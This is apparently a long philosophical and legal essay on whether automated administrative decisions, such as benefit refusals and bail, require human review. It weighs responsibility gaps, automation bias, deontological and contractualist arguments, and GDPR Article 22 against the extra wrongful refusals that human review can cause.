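Supporters of human judges often say that people can explain their decisions and machines cannot. Cox doubts that people can. In a court, people want what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. A judge who rules against someone because of their clothes has not given one, even if the written opinion is sound.

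Machines have trouble meeting this standard when the model is too complicated for anyone to follow, or when people can see the pattern it uses but not why that pattern would justify a decision. For example, a lender might discover that its model marks down people who apply on Tuesdays. Building a simpler model to explain the complicated one does not solve the problem, because the simpler model is only an approximation.

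Cox argues that conscientious judges often fail to give aligned explanations too, and for respectable reasons. In an invented case, a security researcher called Turner sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction. She takes control of the car and turns it, knowing that it will hit a cyclist, Primo, who then sues her. Under one legal theory, Turner must pay because nobody may use another person's body merely as a means of saving others, while under the other, saving the public is a complete defence.

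The judge thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct. Each theory holds that the right answer is obvious, and both treat the wrong ruling as an equally serious mistake, so the judge may rationally flip a coin. If Turner wins the toss, an opinion that mentioned the coin would be wrong on both theories, since neither regards the case as evenly balanced. The judge therefore writes that saving the public is a complete defence, which may be a good justification but isn't the reason Turner won.

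Few cases are so evenly balanced, but Cox argues that the same problem arises when a judge weighs the probability of each theory against the seriousness of being wrong, because the judge's opinion will usually present one theory as correct and leave out the weighing.

The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that human judges, simply because they are human, provide aligned explanations in hard cases. It is weaker where a judge's theories allow the judge to say honestly that the case was close. It hardly applies to a caseworker who refuses a claim because a form is missing and knows that this is the reason. It also doesn't affect Vredenburgh's right, because Primo can use the judge's stated reasons to prepare an appeal, whatever role the coin played. But this does little to support the case for human judges, because if an explanation need only state a rule and good reasons for applying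 it, a machine may be able to provide one too.

A stated reason can also be valuable as a commitment. Lawyers can hold a court to its reasoning in the next case, even if they never learn what went on in the judge's mind. An agency could similarly promise to reconsider any refusal whose stated reason turns out to be false. This would give applicants some protection against an explanation that did not match how the machine reached its decision.

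In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple formulas could reproduce judges' decisions. They studied 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, and analysed 21 of the magistrates who heard them. For each magistrate, they looked for small decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions about things like the defendant's age and pending cases. For 17 of the 21, a tree matched at least 85% of that magistrate's rulings.

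These figures make the magistrates look more mechanical than they were. The researchers had set aside "unexplainable" rulings that no good tree could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. For a magistrate with 33% set aside, a tree that matched 90% of the remaining rulings would match only about 60% of the total. Also, 82.5% of the defendants were not released on a personal bond, which requires no cash payment up front, so a formula that always answered "no" would have been right more than four-fifths of the time across the dataset.

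The unexplainable rulings are the most relevant to individual judgment. In the sample that Manchanda and colleagues checked by hand, every one involved a mistake in the records, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that were not in the database. Some magistrates evidently responded to facts about the person in front of them that a formula would have missed. An agency that replaced the magistrates with decision trees based on their rulings would lose that, even though the trees reproduced most of the rulings.

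The magistrates also seemed to follow different formulas. Each ruled the same way on similar cases about 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. A young defendant who learned the official criteria for release would still not know the most useful fact, which magistrate would hear the case. By Vredenburgh's standard, the court as a whole was opaque, even if each magistrate could explain a ruling well.

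### Responsibility gaps

Answerability requires someone who can be held responsible, as well as someone who can give reasons. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. If the machine learns new behaviour, there may be nobody who could do so. It then seems unfair to blame the maker or operator, and pointless to blame the machine. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon committed an atrocity, the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine would all be poor candidates for blame. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

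Suppose the benefits machine refuses 20 foster carers a new allowance. The developers trained it before the allowance existed, the supervisor saw normal totals, and the caseworker who approved the refusals knew nothing about the change. Each has an excuse, but somebody decided to keep using the machine after the law changed. If testing it again was an obvious precaution, that person is to blame and there is no gap in responsibility. A gap arises only if everyone took reasonable care and the machine still went wrong.

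Buijsman notes that philosophers disagree about whether responsibility is ever entirely missing in such cases. People make blameless mistakes without machines, too. A careful doctor can miss a rare disease, and we do not usually blame anyone. But the patient can ask the doctor what happened, and the doctor can explain, apologise and change the treatment. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci therefore distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in accountability, where there may be nobody who can explain a decision to the person affected or to the public. Accountability gaps are more relevant to oversight because they can exist even when nobody did anything wrong.

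Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 for keeping a system under "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires each outcome to be traceable to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and recognises their responsibility for its effects.

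The machine that refuses foster carers fails the tracking condition because the agency's reason for paying them has no influence on the machine's decisions. A caseworker who signs every file without understanding the machine's weaknesses does not satisfy the tracing condition. Both conditions are demanding, but neither requires a human to approve individual decisions. A simple program could satisfy both, provided that its rules match the law and an official understands the program and accepts responsibility for it.

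### Reviewers who take the blame

Adding a reviewer can appear to close a responsibility gap while putting the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator who had little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. They made errors, but the automation had contributed by leaving them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

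In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They asked 274 participants to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

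Participants with only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group could also reject the AI's choice, but participants across all groups did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was not a real choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. A caseworker who can only approve a refusal or leave the file in a growing backlog is in a similar position.

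The group with one option also made the best decisions, and cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. So people in this experiment performed better only when the AI had in effect chosen for them, which was also when they felt less responsible. Their views of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that they shifted responsibility to the developer.

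The experiment measured how responsible people felt, and people can be responsible without feeling responsible. The feeling is also easy to manipulate. An agency could make its staff feel responsible for decisions they still don't control by adding a second, useless button to the screen. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

### Incentives and answers

One outcome-based argument for holding people responsible is that they take more care when they expect to answer for their mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites experiments that support this within limits. Participants made fewer errors in using an automated aid when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a different part of the task.

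Badly designed blame can make decisions worse. Suppose a caseworker receives ten units of blame for a wrong override but only one for approving a machine's mistake. To minimise blame, the caseworker should override only when more than about 91% sure (10/11) that the machine is wrong, even though overriding whenever they are more than 50% sure would minimise errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools made their decisions less risky for them personally.

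Incentives can also apply to the organisation instead of a reviewer. If the agency owed £200 for each wrongful refusal, 500 of them would cost it £100,000, which would give its managers a reason to improve the machine. The scheme would work only if the wrongful refusals were discovered, but blaming caseworkers has the same limitation. Penalising the organisation makes more sense when it, rather than the caseworker, controls the errors.

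The rule-based argument is that somebody owes the affected person an answer, whether or not giving one improves future decisions. Suppose the agency refuses an applicant on its last day before it closes for good and scraps its machine. There are no future decisions to improve, so incentives give no reason to hold anyone responsible. The applicant still seems entitled to ask why they will not be paid, and to have someone either defend the refusal or admit that it was wrong.

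An automatic letter could state the reasons for a refusal, and a language model could answer follow-up questions, but neither could accept responsibility for the decision. The agency itself might accept it, as companies do when they pay compensation, but then some official has to be able to speak for the agency and withdraw the decision if the applicant has a good objection. Someone who thinks compensation and a clear letter are all an applicant can reasonably expect will reject this argument. It is most persuasive for decisions that accuse a person of something, such as findings of fraud, and don't merely withhold money.

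### Reviewers who cannot detect errors

A reviewer whose name is on a refusal may still be unable to answer for it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income will probably repay. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data included too few people with this sort of work, but accepts the label anyway because the AI has usually been right.

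If the applicant asks for a reason, the officer can offer only the system's track record. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this is not enough when the stakes are high. An answerable person has to give first-order reasons, meaning reasons about the case itself, such as the applicant's income. The researchers consider an error by an officer who relies on the track record more troubling than the same error by a fully automated system, because the organisation put the officer there to exercise judgment.

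Citing a track record can also mislead. A caseworker might tell a refused applicant that the machine is right about 95% of eligible people. But 500 of the machine's 1,500 refusals are wrong, so the applicant has a one in three chance of having been wrongly refused. The caseworker could give all 1,500 the same figure, so each of them learns little from it about their own case.

The loan officer could at least have done better, and so can be blamed. The same is true of some of the pathologists in an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss. In the experiment, 28 pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from an AI, and in 38 of those 67, their first assessment had been correct.

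Responsibility normally requires that a person understood the situation and could affect the outcome, and a reviewer who had no way of detecting errors did not understand the situation. Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of skill. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving targets that an AI system had proposed in Gaza. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. That places the main responsibility on whoever decided to use it that way.

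People can sometimes answer for a result they can't verify. Doctors rely on blood tests they could not perform themselves, but a good doctor can say what the test measures, how often it is wrong and which symptoms would make them doubt it, and can order another. That doctor is answerable for relying on the test. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it is much better than people at something they cannot check.

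A caseworker could be answerable in this limited way if they knew the machine's weaknesses and were free to disregard it. If they didn't choose the machine, don't understand it and can't stop using it, whoever adopted it is the person who can answer for relying on it. Requiring the caseworker's signature would only make it harder for applicants to find that person.

### Judgment at the design stage

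Perhaps the people who design and adopt a machine can provide all the judgment that applicants are owed. Huq, whom Cox quotes, calls the apparent lack of reasoned judgment in machine decisions "something of an optical illusion", because designers have built their judgments into the system in advance.

This is convincing for simple rules. If the law requires ten years of contributions for a pension and an applicant has nine, an official can explain the rule, and legislators can answer for it. As long as the record is accurate, nobody needs to exercise further judgment. But if the applicant says the agency has lost a year of contributions, a designer's reasons for the rule don't resolve the dispute, and someone has to check the record.

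Design-stage judgment covers less when a machine learns its own rule from past cases. The designers can defend their choice of data and target and answer for using the system, but they may not know which combination of facts led it to refuse a particular applicant.

Language models can make a decision depend less on the designer's judgment. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers AI agents that combine battlefield information. A commander might tell an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The commander sets the goal, but the agent can decide which sensors to consult, when it has enough evidence and how to interpret that evidence, such as whether a patch of blue on three cameras is the hostage's clothing. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations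 because human judgment has too little effect on those parts of the process.

An agency could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose it tells a language model to refuse hardship grants to people who have not "exhausted other help", and the model refuses someone because their sister has a spare room. No designer considered spare rooms. An official can answer for the decision to use the model, but nobody has judged that an applicant must move in with a relative before the agency will help. Someone should decide that question, and then the agency can apply the answer to similar cases.

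An agency can usually reopen a benefits decision, unlike a military one. If the agency's duty is to answer people who ask, it can often do so after the machine has decided, by giving each of them an official who has time to read the file, forms an independent view and can change the result. A later review would not be enough where the harm is immediate and irreversible, as in a lethal strike or an eviction.

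In the earlier example, 850 of the 1,500 refused applicants appealed, so the agency would need to provide such an official 850 times rather than 10,000. But 250 of the people it wrongly refused never appealed. Some of them may not have known that they could, and the agency has not met its duty to answer them unless it tells everyone it refuses who they can ask.

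## Weighing a duty to keep a human against better results

The benefits agency wrongly refuses 500 of its 10,000 eligible applicants when it uses the machine alone, and 775 when a caseworker reads every file. If the agency owes every applicant a human decision, it has to explain why 275 more people should go without money that is legally theirs.

The 275 is a net figure, because review restores 200 people's money but takes it from 475 others. So whichever arrangement the agency chooses, some applicants would have been better off under the other. Linda Eggert has raised a similar point about self-driving cars, which might kill fewer people than human drivers but would kill some who would otherwise have lived.

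An agency can sometimes avoid the conflict. If the duty covers only refusals, a caseworker can read just the files that the machine refuses, which restores 200 people's money without harming any eligible applicant. The conflict remains if the duty covers every decision, or if helping one person harms another. For example, a hardship fund with 100 grants cannot restore one applicant's grant without turning someone else away. The figures for full review can represent all such cases. The comparison assumes, in the duty's favor, that five minutes of a caseworker's attention satisfies it.

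### Duties that never yield

An absolutist about the right to a human decision would keep the caseworker regardless of the results. On this view, the 275 refusals would be regrettable, but even 2,750 would not change what the agency ought to do.

Absolutists often distinguish between what someone does and what they fail to prevent. Nearly everyone thinks that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to transplant the organs into five dying ones, and a common explanation is that the surgeon would kill the one but merely fail to save the five. That distinction doesn't help absolutists here, because the agency itself issues every wrongful refusal. It has a duty to give applicants a human decision and a duty to pay those who qualify, and it has to compromise one of them.

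Kant thought a conflict of duties was inconceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes two ways of defending that conclusion. One is to write exceptions into each duty. For example, an agency must not let a machine refuse anyone unless human review would add many wrongful refusals. Many philosophers find such exceptions ad hoc, and this one settles the case without explaining why. The other way, from W. D. Ross, is to give up absolutism and treat each duty as "prima facie", meaning that it binds only if no weightier duty opposes it.

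An absolutist could also deny that there is a conflict, because perhaps the agency owes applicants only reasonable care and not a correct decision, just as courts do not guarantee correct verdicts. But an agency that keeps its review knowing that it adds 275 wrongful refusals would struggle to show that it took reasonable care to avoid them.

### Duties that yield at a threshold

Threshold deontologists hold that a duty binds until keeping it would do too much harm. In *Deontology*, the philosopher Piers Rawling defines a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of acts "but only up to a certain threshold". On this view, the agency must keep its caseworker even though some people lose money as a result, but it may automate once the losses pass the threshold.

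Philosophers usually discuss thresholds for killing or torturing an innocent person, which would be very high. Letting a machine refuse someone a benefit is much less serious, so its threshold should be much lower, but it is hard to say how much lower. If the threshold is 200 extra refusals, the agency may automate, because review adds 275. A neighbouring agency with 5,000 applicants and the same error rates would have to keep its caseworker, because review there would add only about 138 refusals. Yet applicants to both agencies face the same risk. The larger agency could also restore the duty by splitting in two.

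A threshold based on risk avoids this oddity. The duty might yield if human review raised each applicant's chance of a wrongful refusal by more than two percentage points. The change at the line would still be sudden, since review that added 1.9 points would be compulsory and review that added 2.1 would not. Laws often draw lines like this, as with speed limits. It is harder to explain why the line should be near two points rather than twenty, because the idea of a duty to provide a human decision doesn't determine where the line should be.

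A duty that is outweighed may still create other obligations. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, Eggert says that people sometimes have a further responsibility to compensate those whose rights they may have infringed. An agency that automated its decisions because human review did too much harm might therefore owe applicants an explanation and a way to reach a person afterwards.

### Adding up small wrongs

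The claim to a human decision could instead be a reason that always counts for something, but that the agency has to weigh against the harm of wrongful refusals. Let *w* be how badly a machine decision wrongs each applicant, and *D* the harm of a wrongful refusal. If the agency simply adds everything up, it should keep the caseworker only if:

10,000*w* > 275*D*, or *w* > 0.0275*D*

If a wrongful refusal is as bad as losing £1,000, keeping a human is justified only if a machine decision wrongs each applicant as badly as losing more than £27.50. Even a modest objection to machine decisions could therefore justify the extra refusals.

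If the caseworker's five minutes remove only half of the wrong, the threshold for *w* rises to £55. A better machine also raises the threshold, but only up to a point. This caseworker turns 5% of correct payments into refusals, so review would add 500 refusals even if the machine were perfect. Anyone who put *w* above £50 would keep this caseworker however good the machine became.

The threshold is low only because it counts a wrong to all 10,000 applicants, including the 9,500 whom the machine pays. The arguments from respect and equality hardly apply to those 9,500. If we count a wrong only to the 500 people it refuses, then 500*w* must exceed 275*D*, so *w* must exceed £550, and having a machine make the decision would have to be more than half as bad as losing the money.

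Many deontologists would reject this calculation whatever the result. According to the Stanford entry, they hold that a wrong is always a wrong to somebody, and that wrongs to two people can't be added because nobody suffers the total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody is in twice as much pain. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

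In the benefits case, refusing to add up harms across people weakens the argument for the caseworker. The calculation favoured review only because 10,000 small wrongs together outweighed 275 serious harms. Rüger describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache, and thinks it obvious to many people that we should save Ann. If having a machine decide is like the headache, and losing a pension is like the illness, then no number of machine decisions could justify even one extra wrongful refusal. A deontologist who wants to keep the caseworker has to argue that a machine decision seriously wrongs each person, rather than that it wrongs many people.

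Refusing to add up harms to different people also has a drawback, since it implies that five deaths are no worse than one. The philosopher John Taurek is known for the view that the numbers don't count, but few deontologists accept it. Many would save the larger group, and others would toss a coin, perhaps one weighted by the size of each group. Here, the machine would have paid 475 people whom the other arrangement would not, and the other arrangement would have paid 200 whom the machine would not. A coin weighted by those numbers would choose the machine about 70% of the time.

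### Justifying the choice before the fact

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two limits on reasonable rejection. People can object only on behalf of a single individual, so the theory compares complaints without adding them together. They also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

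Contractualists disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after anyone knows who will be harmed. Rüger explains the disagreement with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. A safe vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If complaints are compared afterwards, the safe vaccine is better, because the risky one would leave about 1,000 children dead, each with a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. If complaints are compared beforehand, anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose the risky vaccine. Frick argues that this makes the risky vaccine justifiable to every child.

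Before the agency decides anything, each applicant has a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal from the machine and a 7.75% chance with review. An applicant who cares only about the money has good reason to prefer the machine. An applicant who also objects to machine decisions would compare *w* + 0.05*D* for the machine with 0.0775*D* for review, and should prefer review only if *w* is more than 0.0275*D*.

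Adding everyone's wrongs and harms produced the same figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism warns that justification before the fact could collapse into utilitarianism in practice when everyone faces the same risks and benefits. The reasoning still differs, because each applicant weighs a wrong to themselves against a risk to themselves, and nobody has to accept a loss for someone else's benefit. A deontologist who objects to adding wrongs and harms across people therefore needs a different objection to this argument.

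One good objection is that some applicants' risks are far from average. In an earlier example, the machine was certain to refuse all 20 foster carers. A caseworker who corrected 40% of its mistakes would give each of them a 40% chance of getting the money. Their complaint against the machine is much stronger than anyone else's complaint against review, because review raises other applicants' risk by less than three percentage points. The agency could answer the foster carers' complaint by sending their files to a caseworker, without reviewing the other 9,980.

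The agency can do that only if it knows about the fault. Unless the machine's answers are partly random, each applicant's file already determines the machine's answer, and the agency just hasn't looked. Rüger argues that this kind of ignorance shouldn't change what is right. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one box or at the other 25. If he shoots at the one, which has ordinary glass, he will kill the hostage inside. If he shoots at the 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will permanently disfigure the people inside.

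If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will say you should save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. On Rüger's figures, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 out of 10 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's approach recommends letting him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

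*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by their objective risk rather than by the risk given what anyone knows. This could favour a caseworker whose mistakes depend partly on chance over a machine whose 500 wrongful refusals are already determined. But an agency could choose at random between equally accurate models, as lenders could in an earlier example, and so spread the risk more evenly without accepting 275 more refusals.

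### Justifying the choice after the fact

After the fact, the strongest complaints come from the 475 people who lose money only because of review and the 200 who lose it only without review. If everyone's loss is equally bad, Scanlon's original theory allows the number of people on each side to break the tie. The Stanford entry on contractualism gives the example of a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide does, with five swimmers trapped on one and one on the other. If there were one swimmer on each rock, tossing a coin would be fair. But if the lifeguard tossed a coin with five on one rock, any of the extra four could object that the lifeguard was acting as if they weren't there. By the same reasoning, the agency should choose the machine.

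But a very small change can reverse this conclusion. If being refused by a machine is even slightly worse than being refused by a person, each of the 200 has a slightly stronger complaint than each of the 475. The complaints are then no longer equal, so the size of each group doesn't matter. A strict contractualist would have to keep the caseworker even if review made 4,750 people lose their money instead of 475.

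The philosopher Derek Parfit used an example with the same structure. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single sufferer has the strongest individual complaint, but it seems absurd to let a million people suffer to spare one person a slightly worse fate. According to the Stanford entry, contractualists could treat nearly equal complaints as equal and then favor the larger group. An agency that reasoned this way would choose the machine, unless *w* was large enough to make the two kinds of refusal clearly unequal.

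In 1998, Scanlon favoured justifying risks after the fact. The Stanford entry reports that most contractualists, including Scanlon, now prefer to justify risks beforehand or to combine the two approaches.

### The complaint that remains

If the machine wrongly refuses someone, it isn't enough to tell them that the odds were in their favour. Endörfer illustrates this with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. Everyone living under the flight path faces a one in a million risk of such an injury, and $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. Society could pay that sum to each person who is hit, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance. Before anyone is hit, the two schemes are worth the same to a risk-neutral person, so someone who thinks risks need justifying only in advance has no reason to insist on paying the injured.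 Endörfer argues that it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents.

If a wrongful refusal costs someone £1,000, the agency could give all 10,000 applicants £50 each, or give £1,000 to each of the 500 it wrongly refused. Both would cost £500,000, but the £50 payments would leave each of the 500 people £950 short. They can reasonably demand that the agency find its mistakes and make up for them. They could demand the same if a caseworker had made the mistake, so their demand supports a duty to repair mistakes, not a duty to have a person make the original decision.

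Contractualists can also object to a practice for what Endörfer, following the philosopher Rahul Kumar, calls intrinsic reasons. These concern what it means to permit a kind of conduct, whatever its consequences. In an example from the Stanford entry, city officials have to remove hazardous waste and can either warn the public or do it secretly. Warnings will attract some reckless sightseers, so more people will end up with damaged lungs. Contractualists still favour the warnings, partly because officials who hide the danger fail to treat people as responsible adults.

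Contractualists can therefore accept worse results for the sake of respect, as anyone who wants to keep the caseworker would have to. But the sightseers heard the warnings and could have stayed away, whereas the 475 people whom review harms had only applied for a benefit.

### Letting applicants choose

The agency could give applicants more control by letting each choose between the machine alone and the machine with a caseworker's review. If 4,000 chose review, the agency would wrongly refuse 310 of them and 300 of the other 6,000, for a total of 610. That is 110 more than if the machine decided every case alone. Only people who had asked for review would face the higher risk.

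Whether people can waive a right to a human decision depends on what the right is for. If it protects an applicant's own interests or dignity, it seems reasonable to let the applicant waive it, as Susienka would. If it protects equality among citizens, one person's consent does not waive it for everyone else. If nearly everyone chose automated decisions, the agency might also close its review office, leaving no human review for the few who wanted it.

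Scanlon thinks having a choice can matter even to people who don't actively make one. Someone who forgets to collect their theatre tickets by the deadline has no complaint about missing the play, because they had the opportunity to collect them. But the opportunity has to be fair. If applicants get their payment within a day when a machine decides but wait five weeks for human review, an applicant whose rent is due on Friday will choose the machine whatever they think of human judgment.

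*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person confronts a major choice as their own, and drifting, in which inertia or procedure carries them along. The paper is about choices that can shape a life, such as a career, but an applicant who leaves a pre-ticked box alone is also drifting. The paper adds that disadvantaged people often have less room to experiment, fewer guides they trust and more to lose from a mistake, all of which is likely true of many people who claim benefits.

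Applicants would have a real choice only if waiting times were similar and they knew the error rates. Even then, the average rates could mislead them. A foster carer who compared 5% with 7.75% would choose the machine and be certain to lose the money. The agency can't warn applicants about a fault it hasn't found, so it still has a duty to look for faults even if it offers a choice.

Offering the choice after a refusal would often be better. Applicants would then know what was at stake, and those the machine had already paid would not have to choose.

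### Preventing harm or putting it right

Another possible reason to accept more mistakes is that human mistakes may be easier to put right. Eggert, who has examined this idea in work on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, thinks that rectifying wrongs has value in itself. If two systems did equal harm, that value would be a reason to prefer the one whose harms someone could be held responsible for.

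The system that does less harm may also leave less room for accountability. Eggert doesn't settle whether we should prefer a world with less harm and no accountability to one with more harm, in which victims can get compensation and wrongdoers can face punishment. But Eggert argues that it would be strange to prefer more harm just to give compensation a firmer moral basis. Redressing violations of rights matters because the rights matter, so preventing violations should be the main concern. Eggert allows that accountability may matter more in some cases than in others.

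The conflict is milder for a benefits agency, because it can repay an applicant without finding anyone to blame, as long as someone discovers the mistake. Suppose the agency eventually repays 60% of the people it wrongly refuses under full review, but only 20% of those it wrongly refuses with the machine alone. Then 310 of the 775 people wrongly refused under review never get their money, compared with 400 of the 500 wrongly refused by the machine. Review is better on results alone, even though it makes more mistakes. If the repayment rates were equal, the machine would be better. The agency should therefore count the mistakes that remain after correction, and it may be able to reduce them by making the machine's mistakes easier to find.

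### Why people object to machines making moral decisions

Many people object to machines making moral decisions. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels report five online experiments that explore why. In one, about 700 people considered how an employee or an algorithm would make one of seven decisions for a health insurer, such as whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They thought the algorithm was more likely than the employee to maximise some measurable outcome and ignore everything else, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

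Another 700 people rated how likely they would be to leave an insurer that started using an algorithm for one of these decisions. The average rating was 1.8 out of 5 for choosing who received advertisements and 3.4 for deciding which medicines to cover. People said they were more likely to leave if they saw the decision as a moral matter, or thought maximising was an unacceptable way to make it.

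Two further experiments, with about 600 people in total, tested whether these objections simply reflect doubts about the accuracy of algorithms. Participants were told that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate, then said who should allocate things ranging from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue during a flood. The more they saw a decision as a moral one, the more they leaned towards a person. One of the experiments also measured importance, and how important they considered the decision did not fully explain this. The preference was mild. In the first of the two experiments, the average answer for the decision seen as most moral was 3.1 on a scale from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm).

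The last experiment, with 1,605 people, tested whether maximising was the problem. Participants read about an insurer choosing a new way to decide which medicines to cover. Some also read that the insurer would train the new decision-maker to maximise measurable outcomes. The table shows how likely participants were to leave the insurer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who decides | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
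|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Mentioning maximising roughly halved the gap between the employee and the algorithm, from 0.81 to 0.42. So people object partly to how they expect algorithms to decide. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that the remaining gap may exist because people expect even an employee trained to maximise to consider moral rules. It could also reflect an objection to algorithms as such, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

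None of the experiments asked people to choose between a person and a more accurate machine, so they do not show whether anyone would accept 275 extra refusals to keep a caseworker. Participants may also have suspected a health insurer of maximising its profits. The experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and people may not see a language model that asks about their circumstances as a maximiser.

### Attitudes as evidence of a duty

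Philosophers often use intuitions as evidence. The transplant example is persuasive largely because nearly everyone condemns the surgeon. A widespread objection to machine decisions therefore deserves some weight, but how much depends on whether people would still object if they were better informed. If they object because they think machines maximise, the objection doesn't apply to software that follows a pension rule exactly as legislators wrote it. Participants also objected to an employee who had been trained to maximise, so their attitudes are better evidence of a duty about how to make decisions than of a duty about who should make them.

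Attitudes can also depend on whose interests are at stake. Dietvorst and Bartels cite research in which people wanted the self-driving cars they rode in to protect passengers above all else, but wanted other people's cars to sacrifice passengers for the greater good. A person can't consistently hold both preferences while believing that the same duty applies to everyone.

Dietvorst's practical advice doesn't depend on a duty to keep a human. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he and Bartels work, he suggests that organisations consider giving a person the final say over clearly moral decisions, partly because the decision "will feel more acceptable". Dietvorst and Bartels add that a company that needs to maximise something, such as profit, may do better to have an employee do it, because customers will object less. This may be sound commercial advice, but it should worry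 anyone who believes in a right to a human decision, because an agency could follow it by having a caseworker deliver automated refusals. Applicants might then complain less without getting any more consideration.

Acceptance can still matter because of its effect on results. Suppose some eligible people don't apply because they distrust the machine, but would apply if a caseworker reviewed every file. If at least 290 of the 10,000 stayed away, more people would go without their money than under full review, even though the machine makes fewer mistakes. The agency could test this by offering review in some districts and comparing application numbers. If people came to trust the machine after a few years of prompt and correct payments, this reason for keeping the caseworker would no longer apply.

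## What the law requires and which justification it assumes

Legislators and courts have seldom made clear whether they require human involvement in automated decisions to protect accuracy or to fulfill a duty to the person affected. One way to tell is to ask whether a requirement would still have a point if the machine were more accurate than any human reviewer. If it would, it does more than protect accuracy, and most likely fulfills a duty to that person. Many legal requirements serve both purposes.

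### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or religion.

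The article applies regardless of error rates. Even a bank whose model never made a mistake would need one of the exceptions, which suggests that the article is based on a duty to the person. Because people can waive the right by consenting, it seems to protect their own interests rather than equality among citizens. Accuracy also matters. Under one of the regulation's recitals, which explain its purposes, organisations should use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. The right to contest a decision also helps people get mistakes corrected.

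The right gives limited protection to someone claiming a benefit. A legislature can authorise a machine to decide all 10,000 applications, and the article guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. Under the recital, safeguards should include human intervention in every case, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights on their own. Even where the guarantee applies, the person gets a human review after the machine has decided, which is less than the human decision that Tasioulas defends.

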